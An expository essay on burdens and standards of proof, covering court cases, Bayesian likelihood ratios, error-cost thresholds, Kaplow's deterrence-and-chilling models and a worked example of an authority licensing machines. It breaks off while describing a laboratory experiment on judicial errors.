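# Legal standards and burdens of proof as rules fixed in advance

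## What a proof rule consists of and what it can change

Rules of proof determine how a court decides a case when it cannot be certain of the facts. They set how convincing the evidence must be before the court accepts a claim, such as "the defendant was negligent", and which side loses if the evidence falls short. Legislatures and higher courts fix these rules before anyone knows which cases will arise, so people can learn them and plan around them. Judges have mostly justified the rules by how they divide the risk of a mistaken verdict between the two sides. Economists who study law add that the rules affect what people do long before any trial. The same choices face anyone who must rule on claims they cannot check directly, such as an authority that licenses machines on the maker's word that they are safe.

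### The parts of a proof rule

The proof standard is how convinced the fact-finder (the judge or jury deciding what happened) must be before accepting a claim. It can be written as a numerical threshold, either a minimum probability that the claim is true or a minimum strength of evidence. These two thresholds can lead to different decisions in the same case.

The burden of persuasion is the rule that determines which party loses a claim if the evidence does not reach the threshold. Williams (2003), in *Burdens and Standards in Civil Litigation*, illustrates it with an Australian case, *Nesterczuk v Mortimore*. Two vehicles collided head-on on a straight, level road. Each driver said that the other had swerved onto the wrong side, and each claimed damages. The trial judge could not work out where on the road the collision had happened and dismissed both claims. One argument on appeal was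 that a judge who cannot choose between two drivers should blame both and divide the damages. The High Court of Australia rejected it because, on so little evidence, a finding of shared blame would also have been a guess. Neither driver recovered damages, although on either driver's account one of them was owed some.

Burdens attach to particular claims, so both sides in a case can have something to prove. In an Australian lawsuit to recover a loan, the plaintiff has to prove that the money was a loan and not a gift, and the defendant has to prove any repayment.

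The burden of production, which matters earlier in the trial, is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point or lose it without a full hearing. When one side has finished presenting its evidence, the other can submit that there is no case to answer, and if the judge agrees, the point goes no further. Williams separates both burdens from a "tactical" one, the practical pressure on whoever seems to be losing to produce more evidence. That pressure can move between the sides as witnesses testify, while the burdens of persuasion and production stay where the law put them. According to Williams, lawyers who talk of the burden of proof "shifting" have usually confused these burdens with the tactical one.

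A presumption is a rule that treats a fact as established until the other side rebuts it. Common-law courts, for example, have traditionally presumed the death of a person from whom nobody has heard for seven years. The party who benefits has met its burden for the time being, and the opponent is certain to lose the point without contrary evidence. (The "presumption of innocence" is a looser use of the word. It mostly means that the prosecution carries the burden of persuasion.)

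Together, these parts form an acceptance rule, a full statement of which evidence leads to acceptance and which to refusal, including the result if nobody presents any.

### Three standards and the courts' reasons for them

American courts mainly use three proof standards. Ordinary civil suits require a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim must be more probable than not, or above 50 per cent. Some civil cases where more than money is at stake require clear and convincing evidence, roughly 75 per cent. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, for which 95 per cent is a common illustration. In a survey of federal judges reported in *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982), about two thirds of those who put a number on "clear and convincing" chose between 70 and 80 per cent. McCauliff also noted that the Supreme Court attaches no percentage to any of the standards.

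Civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, do not apply clearly distinct standards of proof in civil and criminal cases, and they phrase their standards in terms of the judge's own belief. The legal economist Louis Kaplow notes that scholars disagree about how demanding these standards are compared with American ones (*Burden of Proof*, 2012).

The main American statement of why criminal cases need the highest standard of proof is the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970). A family court judge in New York had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law set preponderance of the evidence as the standard for juvenile hearings. The boy's lawyer objected that the theft had not been proved beyond a reasonable doubt, and the judge agreed, but replied: "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." The judge sent the boy to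 a training school for 18 months, with possible extensions until he turned 18. New York's highest court upheld the statute and suggested that the difference between the two standards was "tenuous". The difference mattered in this case, because the judge conceded that he might not have found the boy guilty on the same evidence under the higher standard.

The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up a crime, for children as well as adults. Writing for the majority, Justice Brennan cited the liberty and good name a convicted person loses and the public's need for confidence that courts are not condemning innocent people.

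Justice Harlan, concurring in *Winship*, gave a more general reason. A fact-finder can only form a belief about what probably happened, and will sometimes be wrong. A wrong acceptance is accepting a false claim, as when a jury convicts an innocent person. A wrong refusal is refusing a true claim, as when a jury acquits a guilty person. On Harlan's account, a higher standard makes wrong acceptances rarer and wrong refusals more common, so the choice of standard should reflect how bad each error is relative to the other. He thought the two errors were equally bad in a private suit over money, which makes preponderance the natural choice. In a criminal trial, he thought it far worse to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty. Quantifying this comparison gives a formula for the threshold.

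Harlan's version also avoids an objection to Brennan's. Kaplow points out that high stakes alone cannot justify a high standard, because they tend to make mistaken acquittals worse too, and increasing both harms by the same factor does not change their relative weight. The importance of the defendant's liberty justifies "beyond reasonable doubt" only if a wrongful conviction is worse *relative to* a wrongful acquittal. Courts have generally asserted this more than argued for it.

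In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother had petitioned for her son's indefinite confinement in a state mental hospital, and the U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard of proof between preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court described a standard of proof as a way to allocate the risk of error between the parties. It rejected preponderance because a person facing confinement stands to lose much more than the state and so should not share that risk equally. It also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, reasoning that commitment is not punishment, that doctors and relatives keep watching the patient and can get a mistake corrected, and that leaving a seriously ill person untreated is not obviously better than committing a healthy one.

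The Court's further reason was that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is both ill and dangerous. If no obtainable evidence can meet a threshold, every claim will fail, including the true ones. Whoever sets a threshold therefore needs some idea of what evidence is available, as well as a view about which mistakes are worse.

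Outside such cases, preponderance remains the default. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the company replied that they were "outside salesmen", who are exempt from the overtime law. The employer carries the burden of persuasion on exemptions, and the lower courts had required clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the employer had to prove the exemption only by a preponderance of the evidence, a standard that lets the parties share the risk of error roughly equally. A higher civil standard requires a statute that sets one, a constitutional right at stake (as in *Addington*), or unusually coercive government action against an individual, such as taking away citizenship.

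The case illustrates that who must prove something and how well they must prove it are separate choices. The employees argued that employers should face a higher standard because they control much of the evidence. The Court answered that employers also control much of the evidence in employment-discrimination suits, where the preponderance standard still applies.

### What evidence does to a probability

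Reading a standard as a probability requires some way to get from evidence to a number. The prior is the probability that a claim is true before the fact-finder sees the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects them. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, stated in odds, then says:

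posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example in which a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene. Before the match, the probability that he is the source of the crime-scene blood is 1 per cent, so the odds are 1 to 99. A match is certain if he is the source and has a 5 per cent chance of occurring by coincidence if he is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100 divided by 5, or 20. The posterior odds are 20 to 99, so the posterior probability is 20/119, or about 17 per cent. Someone who reasons that the defendant is 95 per cent likely to be the source because only 5 per cent of non-sources match commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

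With a prior of 50 per cent, the same match would have produced odds of 20 to 1, or a posterior of about 95 per cent. It therefore matters whether a threshold applies to the likelihood ratio or to the posterior. The claims against both defendants would meet a threshold set at a likelihood ratio of at least 20, but only the claim against the defendant with the 50 per cent prior would meet one set at a posterior above 50 per cent.

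The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the probabilistic approach to proof a minority view among legal scholars. One rival view is that the version of events that best explains the evidence should win. A well-known puzzle challenges numerical thresholds. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Any spectator picked at random is 50.1 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, which meets the preponderance threshold, but it would be odd for the organisers to win a suit against him on that figure alone. Probabilists have several replies. One, from the legal theorist Dahlman, is that a verdict on such evidence gives nobody an added reason to behave lawfully, since a spectator who paid could be sued on the same grounds as one who did not. On this view, the problem is the verdict's effect on conduct, however accurate it is. Numbers remain useful for comparing proof rules, even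 if juries never hear them.

### The order of events

Dahlman's reply only makes sense if the verdict comes at the end of a longer sequence:

1. An authority announces the rule.
2. People act, knowing the rule.
3. The parties gather evidence.
4. They disclose some of it.
5. The decision-maker accepts or refuses the claim.

*Winship* shows the first step changing the fifth with everything in between held fixed. But a rule announced at the start can change the middle steps too. Imagine that the employer in *E.M.D. Sales* had known for years that it would need clear and convincing evidence for any exemption. (The Supreme Court decided the case from the established default and did not go into effects of this kind.)

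The employer might have paid its sales representatives overtime to be safe. If they were legally entitled to it, this is deterrence, in which the prospect of liability discourages a harmful act. If they were outside salesmen, and so not entitled to it, this is chilling, in which the prospect of *mistaken* liability discourages something harmless or useful. Kaplow argues that proof rules should be set by weighing these two effects, and gives the example of chilling in which doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of malpractice suits.

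A stricter standard would also change which evidence employers record and disclose. An employer who expects a manager's testimony to be enough has little reason to log which sales each representative made. A stricter standard may make the log worth keeping, unless even a good log would probably fail to meet it, in which case the employer may not bother. If the log contains both favorable and unfavorable evidence, an employer who would lose without it might as well disclose it, but one who could win without it has every reason to withhold it.

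All of this depends on people believing that the decision-maker will apply the rule. By the fifth step, the conduct is in the past and the evidence has been presented, and the announced rule may look wrong for the case. Commitment means announcing an acceptance rule before the evidence arrives and applying it even if one would then prefer a different decision.

### A licensing authority and 100 makers

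Suppose 100 makers each tell an authority that their machine is safe. Thirty of the claims are true and 70 are false. The authority knows these totals, perhaps from past experience, but can't tell by looking which machines are safe. The prior probability that a randomly picked maker's claim is true is therefore 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7.

The authority judges it three times as bad to let an unsafe machine into use (a wrong acceptance) as to keep a safe one out (a wrong refusal). A wrong acceptance therefore counts as 3 units of harm, a wrong refusal as 1, and a correct decision as 0. The authority has not yet chosen a threshold, decided who must provide the evidence, or said what happens to a maker who provides none. The number of true claims is fixed at 30 only in the simplest version of the example. If makers expect an easy licence, fewer may make the effort to build a safe machine,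 and if they expect refusal whatever they show, those with safe machines may not apply.

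## Setting the threshold when the cases are given

The licensing authority's task is simplest if its rule affects only its own decisions. The 100 makers have already built their machines, 30 safe and 70 unsafe, and they will submit the same evidence whatever the rule. The authority only has to decide how strong that evidence must be.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

The usual answer goes back to an article by the legal scholar John Kaplan, *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Kaplan treated a verdict as a choice under uncertainty, in which the fact-finder should pick the option with the lower expected cost. Let p be the posterior probability that the claim is true, A the cost of a wrong acceptance and R the cost of a wrong refusal. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Refusing is a mistake with probability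 p, so its expected cost is p × R. Accepting is the cheaper option when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, which rearranges to:

accept if p > A / (A + R)

If the two errors are equally bad, as Harlan thought they were in suits over money, the threshold is one half. The licensing authority assigns a loss of 3 to licensing an unsafe machine and 1 to refusing a safe one, so its threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. If a machine is 80 per cent likely to be safe, licensing it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and refusing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the authority should license it. At 70 per cent, the expected losses are 0.9 and 0.7, so it should refuse.

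A fact-finder who only wants to be right as often as possible should accept every claim that is more probable than not. Kaplan's formula gives the same rule when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so aiming at the truth still requires a judgment about how much each kind matters. This answers an objection raised in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Kaplan's article, *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, that judges and jurors should perhaps aim at the truth and ignore consequences.

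Someone still has to judge how bad a mistaken verdict would be. *Mathematical Model for Jury Decisions* (2011) explains a version for juries, proposed by Kaplan and Alan Cullison, in which each juror has to measure their own repugnance at a mistaken verdict. Two jurors who agree completely about the evidence could therefore vote differently. An authority that announces a threshold in advance makes this judgment once, for every case.

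### How strong the evidence has to be

In odds, the formula becomes a minimum likelihood ratio:

accept if likelihood ratio > (A / R) × (prior odds that the claim is false)

For the authority, the right-hand side is 3 × 70/30 = 7. It should license a machine only on evidence that is more than seven times as probable from a safe machine as from an unsafe one. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, points out that every standard defined by a minimum posterior has this form. The standards differ only in the multiplier, which is 1 for preponderance, 3 for a 75 per cent threshold and 19 for a 95 per cent one. The likelihood ratio needed therefore varies a great deal with the prior:

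| Prior probability that the claim is true | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 171 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 7 | 44 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 2.1 |

Where the required ratio is below 1, the claim succeeds even on evidence that counts somewhat against it.

Suppose the authority has an inspection that 90 per cent of safe machines pass and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, which is enough to justify a licence. The authority would license 27 safe machines and 7 unsafe ones and wrongly refuse 3 safe ones, for a total loss of 7 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 24. Refusing every machine would give a loss of 30. If instead 20 per cent of unsafe machines pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls to 4.5, and a machine that has passed is only about 66 per cent likely to be safe. Licensing every machine that passed would then give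 a loss of 14 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 45, so the authority should refuse every machine, although a preponderance rule would license those that passed.

With the better inspection, the authority makes seven wrong acceptances and three wrong refusals, even though it considers wrong acceptances three times as bad. That weighting determines what it does with each machine, but the number of mistakes of each kind also depends on the mix of machines and the quality of the inspection. The same distinction applies to the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. But courts using that threshold would not necessarily acquit ten guilty people for each innocent person they convict.

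Using the prior at all is controversial in court because it means judging people partly by what others like them have done. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that civil courts in effect start both sides at even odds for the sake of fairness, and that this makes their decisions less accurate. One of his examples is the doctrine that lets a plaintiff reach a jury by showing that the accident was of a kind that seldom happens without negligence. Such an accident is more probable if the defendant was negligent than if not, so a court that starts from even odds will always put the probability of negligence above 50 per cent, however rare negligence is.

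The licensing authority would make a similar mistake if it assumed even odds for every maker. A likelihood ratio above 3 would then seem sufficient, and the authority would license machines on the weaker inspection, at a cost of 45 instead of 30. Kaplow accepts that priors are disputed but thinks that ignoring them would do real damage in permit decisions. He notes that no doctor would interpret a test without asking how common the disease is.

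### Permitting and forbidding future conduct

Kaplow analyses decisions about what someone may do in the future separately from verdicts on past acts. These decisions include zoning, merger approval and the licensing of drivers, doctors and power plants. He finds the best threshold by asking what a very small change in it would do. He works with prohibitions, but the same reasoning applies to licences.

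If the authority lowers its threshold slightly, it will also license machines whose evidence fell just short of the old one. The added harm is the number of unsafe machines, times the probability that an unsafe machine produces evidence of that strength, times the average net harm from licensing one. The added benefit is the same product for safe machines, with net benefit in place of net harm. The threshold is right when the two are equal. In the example, the number of unsafe machines times the harm from each is 70 × 3 = 210, and the number of safe machines times the benefit from each is 30 × 1 = 30. Harm and benefit are therefore equal only where the evidence is seven times as probable from a safe machine as from an unsafe one, the same likelihood ratio as before.

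An unsafe machine still benefits its owner, so the net harm from licensing it is the harm to others minus that benefit. The harm from refusing a safe machine is the benefit its owner loses. A larger private benefit therefore makes wrongly licensing a machine less harmful and wrongly refusing one more harmful, and the two harms would be equal only by coincidence.

Kaplow uses the example of a driving test, in which an examiner should need to be much surer of an applicant who wants to carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence. He gives no figures, but suppose that driving is worth 1 unit to any applicant, and that an unsafe driver does 2 units of harm in a car and 20 in a chemical tanker. Refusing a safe driver loses 1 unit in either case, while accepting an unsafe one does a net harm of 2 − 1 = 1 unit in a car and 20 − 1 = 19 units in a tanker. The examiner should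 therefore be at least 50 per cent sure that an applicant is safe to drive a car, and at least 95 per cent sure for a tanker.

The best threshold can be even more extreme. In one of Kaplow's examples, a treatment helps a patient who has the disease a hundred times as much as it harms one who does not. If 20 per cent of patients have the disease, doctors should treat everyone, even if the only available test is worthless. In another, an activity is initially 80 per cent likely to be harmful, but banning a harmless activity would do a hundred times as much damage as banning a harmful one would prevent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability of harm to about 98 per cent, which is still too low to justify a ban.

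The preponderance standard does not account for this, and Kaplow presumes that agencies licensing drugs or nuclear plants do not use it. Even courts weigh consequences when they regulate future conduct. For example, a US court deciding whether to grant a permanent injunction has to consider the balance of hardships between the parties.

### Drug approval, disease by disease

Drug approval conventionally uses the same threshold for every disease. Trials typically give an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. This is not the posterior probability that a drug that passes is ineffective. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the rate would be if the US Food and Drug Administration minimised the expected harm from its errors. For pancreatic cancer, they put the best rate between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, roughly ten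 times the convention. For prostate cancer, they put it between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, which is stricter than the convention.

An earlier working paper of the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), applies the method to 25 leading causes of death. It measures the harm of rejecting a drug that works by the severity of the disease, based on deaths and years lived with disability, on a scale where 1 is death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The harm of approving a drug that does not work is the average severity of the adverse effects of medical treatment, 0.07. With these scores, the error-cost formula justifies approving a drug for pancreatic cancer once it is more than about 9 per cent likely to work, against roughly 60 per cent for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted harm during the trial, both to patients taking a useless drug and to everyone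 waiting for a good one. The best trial for pancreatic cancer was therefore smaller, with 1,027 patients in each group against 2,414 for prostate cancer.

The contrast between the diseases is more reliable than the exact percentages. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that every drug had a 50 per cent chance of working before the trial. If the true figure were 10 per cent, the required likelihood ratio would be nine times as high. They also used the same figure for side effects in every disease, though a company's earlier trials might show that a particular drug is far more or less toxic than that. They treated the supply of drugs as fixed, but the approval rule affects which drugs companies try to develop.

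### Whether a proof standard is a probability at all

Everything so far assumes that a proof standard is a minimum probability, but critics say this does not fit how courts treat claims with several elements. Cheng gives the example of a plaintiff who must prove that the defendant drove negligently, that the negligence caused a crash, and that the crash injured her neck. Suppose the elements are independent and each is 60 per cent likely. Each is above 50 per cent, so she wins on the usual account of the law. But the probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. If the elements are related, this probability will usually be higher, but it cannot exceed that of the least likely element.

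Cheng proposes dropping the 50 per cent threshold and comparing the plaintiff's account with each rival account separately. Suppose the plaintiff must prove two independent elements, each with a probability of 60 per cent. Her full account then has a probability of 36 per cent. The two rival accounts in which only one element fails have 24 per cent each, and the account in which both fail has 16 per cent. The plaintiff's account is the most probable of the four, so she wins. On this view, the 50 per cent figure is correct only when the defendant's account is the exact opposite of the plaintiff's, as when they dispute only whether he was speeding.

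This describes trials better than the simple threshold does, but the result depends on how finely one divides the accounts. Cheng lets the defendant say "I was driving carefully", which covers many possible speeds, but not "either I was careful or her injury was old", because that combines two elements. The procedure scholar Kevin Clermont has also objected that the law does not require defendants to offer any account. Cheng answers that the jury will construct the best one it can for a silent defendant.

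The comparison can also lead to worse decisions. A court that awards damages when the plaintiff's case is 36 per cent likely to be true will be wrong 64 per cent of the time, and if the two errors are equally bad, it should refuse them. Cheng concedes that if trials exist to maximise social welfare, judging each story in isolation is almost certainly not the best method. He defends it on the assumption that courts are looking for a single stable account.

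A licensing authority has no such reason to prefer the most probable story. If a machine is safe only when its brakes, steering and software are all sound, and each is independently 90 per cent likely to be sound, the machine is about 73 per cent likely to be safe. The authority should refuse it, because the harm comes from the whole machine. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer for this kind of decision, although it troubles legal scholars.

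The evidence scholar Ronald Allen goes further than Cheng. His theory of relative plausibility, developed with Michael Pardo, is a version of the view that fact-finders should accept the best explanation. It holds that they do not calculate probabilities at all, which fits psychologists' finding that jurors organise testimony into stories. Cheng replies that statisticians also test hypotheses by comparing them, so explanation and probability are compatible. Allen may well be right about jurors, but whoever sets the standard still has to say how much better the winning explanation must be when one mistake is worse than the other. The error-cost formula is one way to decide this.

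In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe objects to using mathematics even in designing trial procedures. He thinks its usefulness is greatly exaggerated and that, even if it made trials more accurate, it would conflict with other important values. That is a reason for caution when a verdict does more than sort true claims from false ones, as a criminal conviction does. The objection has less force against a permit for a machine, where the main purpose is to prevent harm.

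### Signs of a badly set threshold

Anyone who sets a threshold t implicitly treats a wrong acceptance as t/(1 − t) times as bad as a wrong refusal. An authority that requires 95 per cent for both cars and chemical tankers treats wrongly licensing a driver as 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing one in both cases. If nobody at the authority would defend that ratio for cars, the threshold for cars is wrong.

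Montazerhodjat and Lo ran this check on drug trials. They found that a conventional trial, with a 2.5 per cent chance of passing an ineffective drug and a 90 per cent chance of passing an effective one, would best suit a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02. All 25 diseases in their study were more severe than that, and all but one were more common.

The outcomes of borderline cases provide another check. Under a 75 per cent threshold, about a quarter of the machines that only just qualified should turn out to be unsafe. If half of them do, the authority is overrating the evidence or using too high a prior, and its real threshold is nearer 50 per cent. The check works only for machines the authority licensed, because refused machines are never tested in use.

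A long run of refusals does not show that the threshold is too high. With the weaker inspection, the authority is right to refuse all 100 machines, even though 30 are safe. Lowering the threshold to let the safe machines through would raise the total cost from 30 to 45. An inspection that fewer unsafe machines could pass would reduce the cost to 24.

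## Setting the threshold when the rule changes conduct

Suppose now that the 100 makers have not yet built their machines, and each knows the authority's rule before deciding whether to make its machine safe. A licence is worth 100 to every maker. The cost of a safe design ranges from almost nothing to almost 100, spread evenly across the makers. The authority has only the weaker inspection, which passes 90 per cent of safe machines and 20 per cent of unsafe ones.

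If the authority announces that it will license every machine that passes, a safe design raises a maker's expected earnings from 20 to 90. The 70 makers who can build a safe machine for less than 70 will do so. A machine that passes is then about 91 per cent likely to be safe, well above the authority's threshold of 75 per cent. Refusing every machine was better than this rule when 30 machines were safe and 70 unsafe whatever the authority did. If the authority announced now that it would refuse every machine, no maker would spend anything on safety.

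Kaplow's work on this problem is about legal sanctions, so the claim to accept or reject is an accusation that someone committed a harmful act.

### Deterrence alone

Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, starts with people who choose between a harmful act and a benign alternative, which may simply be doing nothing. The model uses these quantities:

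- b is the benefit a person gets from the harmful act, and h is the harm it does to others.
- π is the probability that the authorities examine what a person did, and s is the sanction, a fine.
- p_H is the probability that a person whom they examine pays the fine after committing the harmful act, and p_B is the same probability for a person who chose the benign alternative.

Someone who commits the harmful act expects to pay πp_H s, and someone who abstains expects to pay πp_B s because of mistakes. A person therefore commits the act only if

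b > π(p_H − p_B)s

Kaplow assumes that the fine is too small, or examination too rare, to deter everyone whose act does more harm than good. More deterrence is then always better, and the best threshold maximizes the gap between p_H and p_B. Suppose that a lax threshold leads to a fine for 90 per cent of harmful acts and 30 per cent of benign ones, a middle threshold for 80 and 10 per cent, and a strict one for 50 and 2 per cent. The gaps are 60, 70 and 48 percentage points, so the middle threshold deters most.

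With a continuous range of thresholds, lowering the threshold raises both probabilities. Let p_B′ be the rise in p_B for each unit rise in p_H. The gap is widest where

p_B′ = 1

Below that point, relaxing the threshold further catches more harmful acts than benign ones. Because p_B′ is also the inverse of the likelihood ratio of evidence that just meets the threshold, the condition amounts to accepting an accusation whenever the evidence is more probable given a harmful act than given a benign one.

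The harm h does not appear in this condition because both errors reduce the incentive to abstain from the harmful act. Letting off a guilty person makes the act more attractive, and fining an innocent one makes abstaining less attractive. Each lost point of deterrence harms society by the same amount whichever error caused it, so the amount cancels out.

This is not the preponderance rule, because preponderance depends on how many people commit the act. Let b_H be the benefit at which a person is just indifferent, and F_H(b_H) the share of people with smaller benefits, who abstain. Evidence at the threshold makes guilt exactly 50 per cent likely when

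p_B′ = (1 − F_H(b_H)) / F_H(b_H)

If 5 per cent of people commit the act, the prior odds of guilt are 5/95, so preponderance requires a likelihood ratio of 19, while maximum deterrence requires a ratio of only 1. Some earlier work, including that of Dominique Demougin and Claude Fluet, treats the two rules as equivalent, which is correct only if the court assumes that half of all people are guilty.

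### Adding the acts that the rule chills

So far, a mistaken sanction does no damage except to make abstaining less attractive. Kaplow's main model adds people with an opportunity to do something useful that might look harmful, such as a firm whose promotional price could be mistaken for an attempt to drive out competitors. For every harmful opportunity there are γ benign ones, each worth b to the person who has it and harmless to everyone else.

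People now take a harmful opportunity if it is worth more to them than b_H = πp_H s, and a benign one if it is worth more than b_B = πp_B s. Lowering the threshold deters some people at the first margin and chills others at the second. The best threshold balances the two effects:

f_H(b_H) × (h − b_H) = γ × p_B′ × f_B(b_B) × b_B

On the left, f_H(b_H) is the density of people who are just indifferent about committing the harmful act, so it measures how many people a slightly higher expected fine would deter. Each person deterred gives up a benefit of b_H but spares others the harm h. On the right, f_B(b_B) is the density of people who are just indifferent about the benign act. When one of them is deterred, that person loses b_B and nobody gains. The factor γ measures the number of benign opportunities, and p_B′ converts a rise in the chance of sanctioning harmful acts into the resulting rise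 for benign ones.

Since 1/p_B′ is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, the condition can also take the form of the previous section's formula, as a minimum likelihood ratio:

best rule: γ × f_B(b_B) × b_B / [f_H(b_H) × (h − b_H)]

preponderance: γ × (1 − F_B(b_B)) / (1 − F_H(b_H))

Here F_B(b_B) is the share of benign opportunities that people pass up. The preponderance rule depends on how many people went ahead with each kind of act, because those are the people who might be in court, whereas the best rule depends on how many people are about to change their minds and what society gains or loses when they do. Requiring a probability of 75 or 95 per cent instead of 50 only multiplies the preponderance formula by 3 or 19, so the higher standards also leave out these changes in behaviour and their social effects.

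In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) proves that more serious harm lowers the best threshold and that a greater number of benign opportunities raises it. He also shows that under the best rule, the probability of guilt in a borderline case could be almost anything. Hardly any evidence should justify a sanction if the harm is close to zero, and almost any evidence should justify one if the harm is enormous.

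### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 opportunities to commit a harmful act, with benefits spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each act would cause harm of 150. There are also N opportunities to commit a benign act, with benefits spread evenly from 0 to 50. The probability of detection times the sanction is 100, so the expected fine under the lax threshold is 90 for a harmful act and 30 for a benign one. The fine is a transfer between parties, so it does not count as a loss.

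| | Lax | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fine, harmful act | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Expected fine, benign act | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Harmful acts committed | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Average harm minus benefit | 55 | 60 | 75 |
| Loss from harmful acts | 550 | 1,200 | 3,750 |
| Benign acts chilled | 60% | 20% | 4% |
| Average benefit of a chilled act | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Loss per benign opportunity | 9 | 1 | 0.04 |

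The total loss is 550 + 9N under the lax threshold, 1,200 + N under the middle one and 3,750 + 0.04N under the strict one. The lax threshold gives the lowest loss when N is below about 81, the strict one when N is above about 2,656, and the middle one in between.

With 1,000 benign opportunities, the middle threshold is best, at a loss of 2,200, but a preponderance rule would lead to the strict threshold. Suppose the authorities examine every act and the fine is 100. Under the strict threshold, people commit 50 harmful acts and 960 benign ones. Evidence that meets this threshold turns up in 25 of the harmful cases and about 19 of the benign ones, so the accused in those cases is probably guilty. Evidence that would meet only the middle threshold turns up in 15 harmful cases and 77 benign ones, so a court applying preponderance would not act on it. The total loss under the strict threshold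 is 3,790.

The better rule fines 16 guilty people and 80 innocent ones. A judge looking at a defendant who is 17 per cent likely to be guilty will be tempted to abandon it, since the conduct is already past. The rule is still better in the model because the only harm counted from a mistaken fine is the loss of the useful acts it discourages. If each mistaken fine is also an injustice worth more than about 26 units, the strict threshold becomes better. We cannot determine how bad the error is in itself by studying incentives.

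Raising the threshold does not always protect the innocent either. Suppose a very lax threshold sanctions 45 per cent of benign acts. Only 100 of the 1,000 people with benign opportunities then go ahead, and 45 of them are fined by mistake. If the threshold is raised to the lax one in the table, 400 go ahead and 120 are fined. Each benign act is less likely to be sanctioned, but so many more people act that mistaken sanctions more than double. Raising the threshold increases mistaken sanctions whenever b_B × f_B(b_B) is greater than 1 − F_B(b_B), which in this example means whenever the expected fine for a benign act is above 25. A low number of mistaken sanctions can therefore be a sign that the rule has deterred almost everyone from acting.

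The example also explains Kaplow's criticism of an article by the economists Daniel Rubinfeld and David Sappington (1987), which gave each type of error a fixed cost, as the error-cost formula does. The most valuable benign act that people forgo is worth 2 under the strict threshold and 30 under the lax one, while deterring one more harmful act saves 100 under the strict threshold and 60 under the lax one. Because these costs depend on the threshold, nobody can look them up first and then use them to calculate the threshold. Treating the costs as fixed does no harm in the model with deterrence alone, where the two costs change together.

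### Fines, investigations and prison

Deterrence also depends on the size of the fine. If the authorities adopt the strict threshold and raise the fine from 100 to 160, the expected fine for a harmful act is still 80, as under the middle threshold. For a benign act, it falls from 10 to 3.2. With 1,000 benign opportunities, the total loss drops from 2,200 to about 1,300. Kaplow argues more generally that a higher sanction with a stricter threshold deters fewer benign acts than a lower sanction with a laxer one. He admits that this conflicts with actual law, which uses moderate sanctions for minor wrongs. The approach also depends on people being able to pay the higher fine.

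More frequent inspections have a similar advantage because they bring in both strong and weak cases, while a laxer threshold adds only weak ones. But inspections cost money, so relaxing the threshold somewhat may still be worthwhile.

When the authorities investigate only after harm has occurred, as the police do after a car theft, an innocent person can get caught up in a case only if someone else has committed the harmful act. Better deterrence therefore means fewer investigations and so less chilling, which is a reason to set a lower threshold than under routine monitoring.

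Imprisonment is a cost to society, not a transfer, whether or not the prisoner is guilty. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) argue that this alone can justify a bias against wrongful convictions, even if they are no worse in themselves than wrongful acquittals. A wrongful acquittal weakens deterrence but saves the cost of imprisonment. Kaplow is less sure that costly punishment calls for a stricter threshold. Under a stricter threshold, courts convict a smaller share of defendants, but fewer people are deterred, so more end up in court.

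### Laboratory tests

The model with deterrence alone predicts that, for people who care only about their average payoff, fining one more innocent person in a hundred undermines deterrence exactly as much as letting off one more guilty person in a hundred. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) tested this with 192 students in Milan in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*. Each student started with a sum, usually €10, and could take another €10 from an anonymous partner. Thieves kept what they took but faced a €10 fine.

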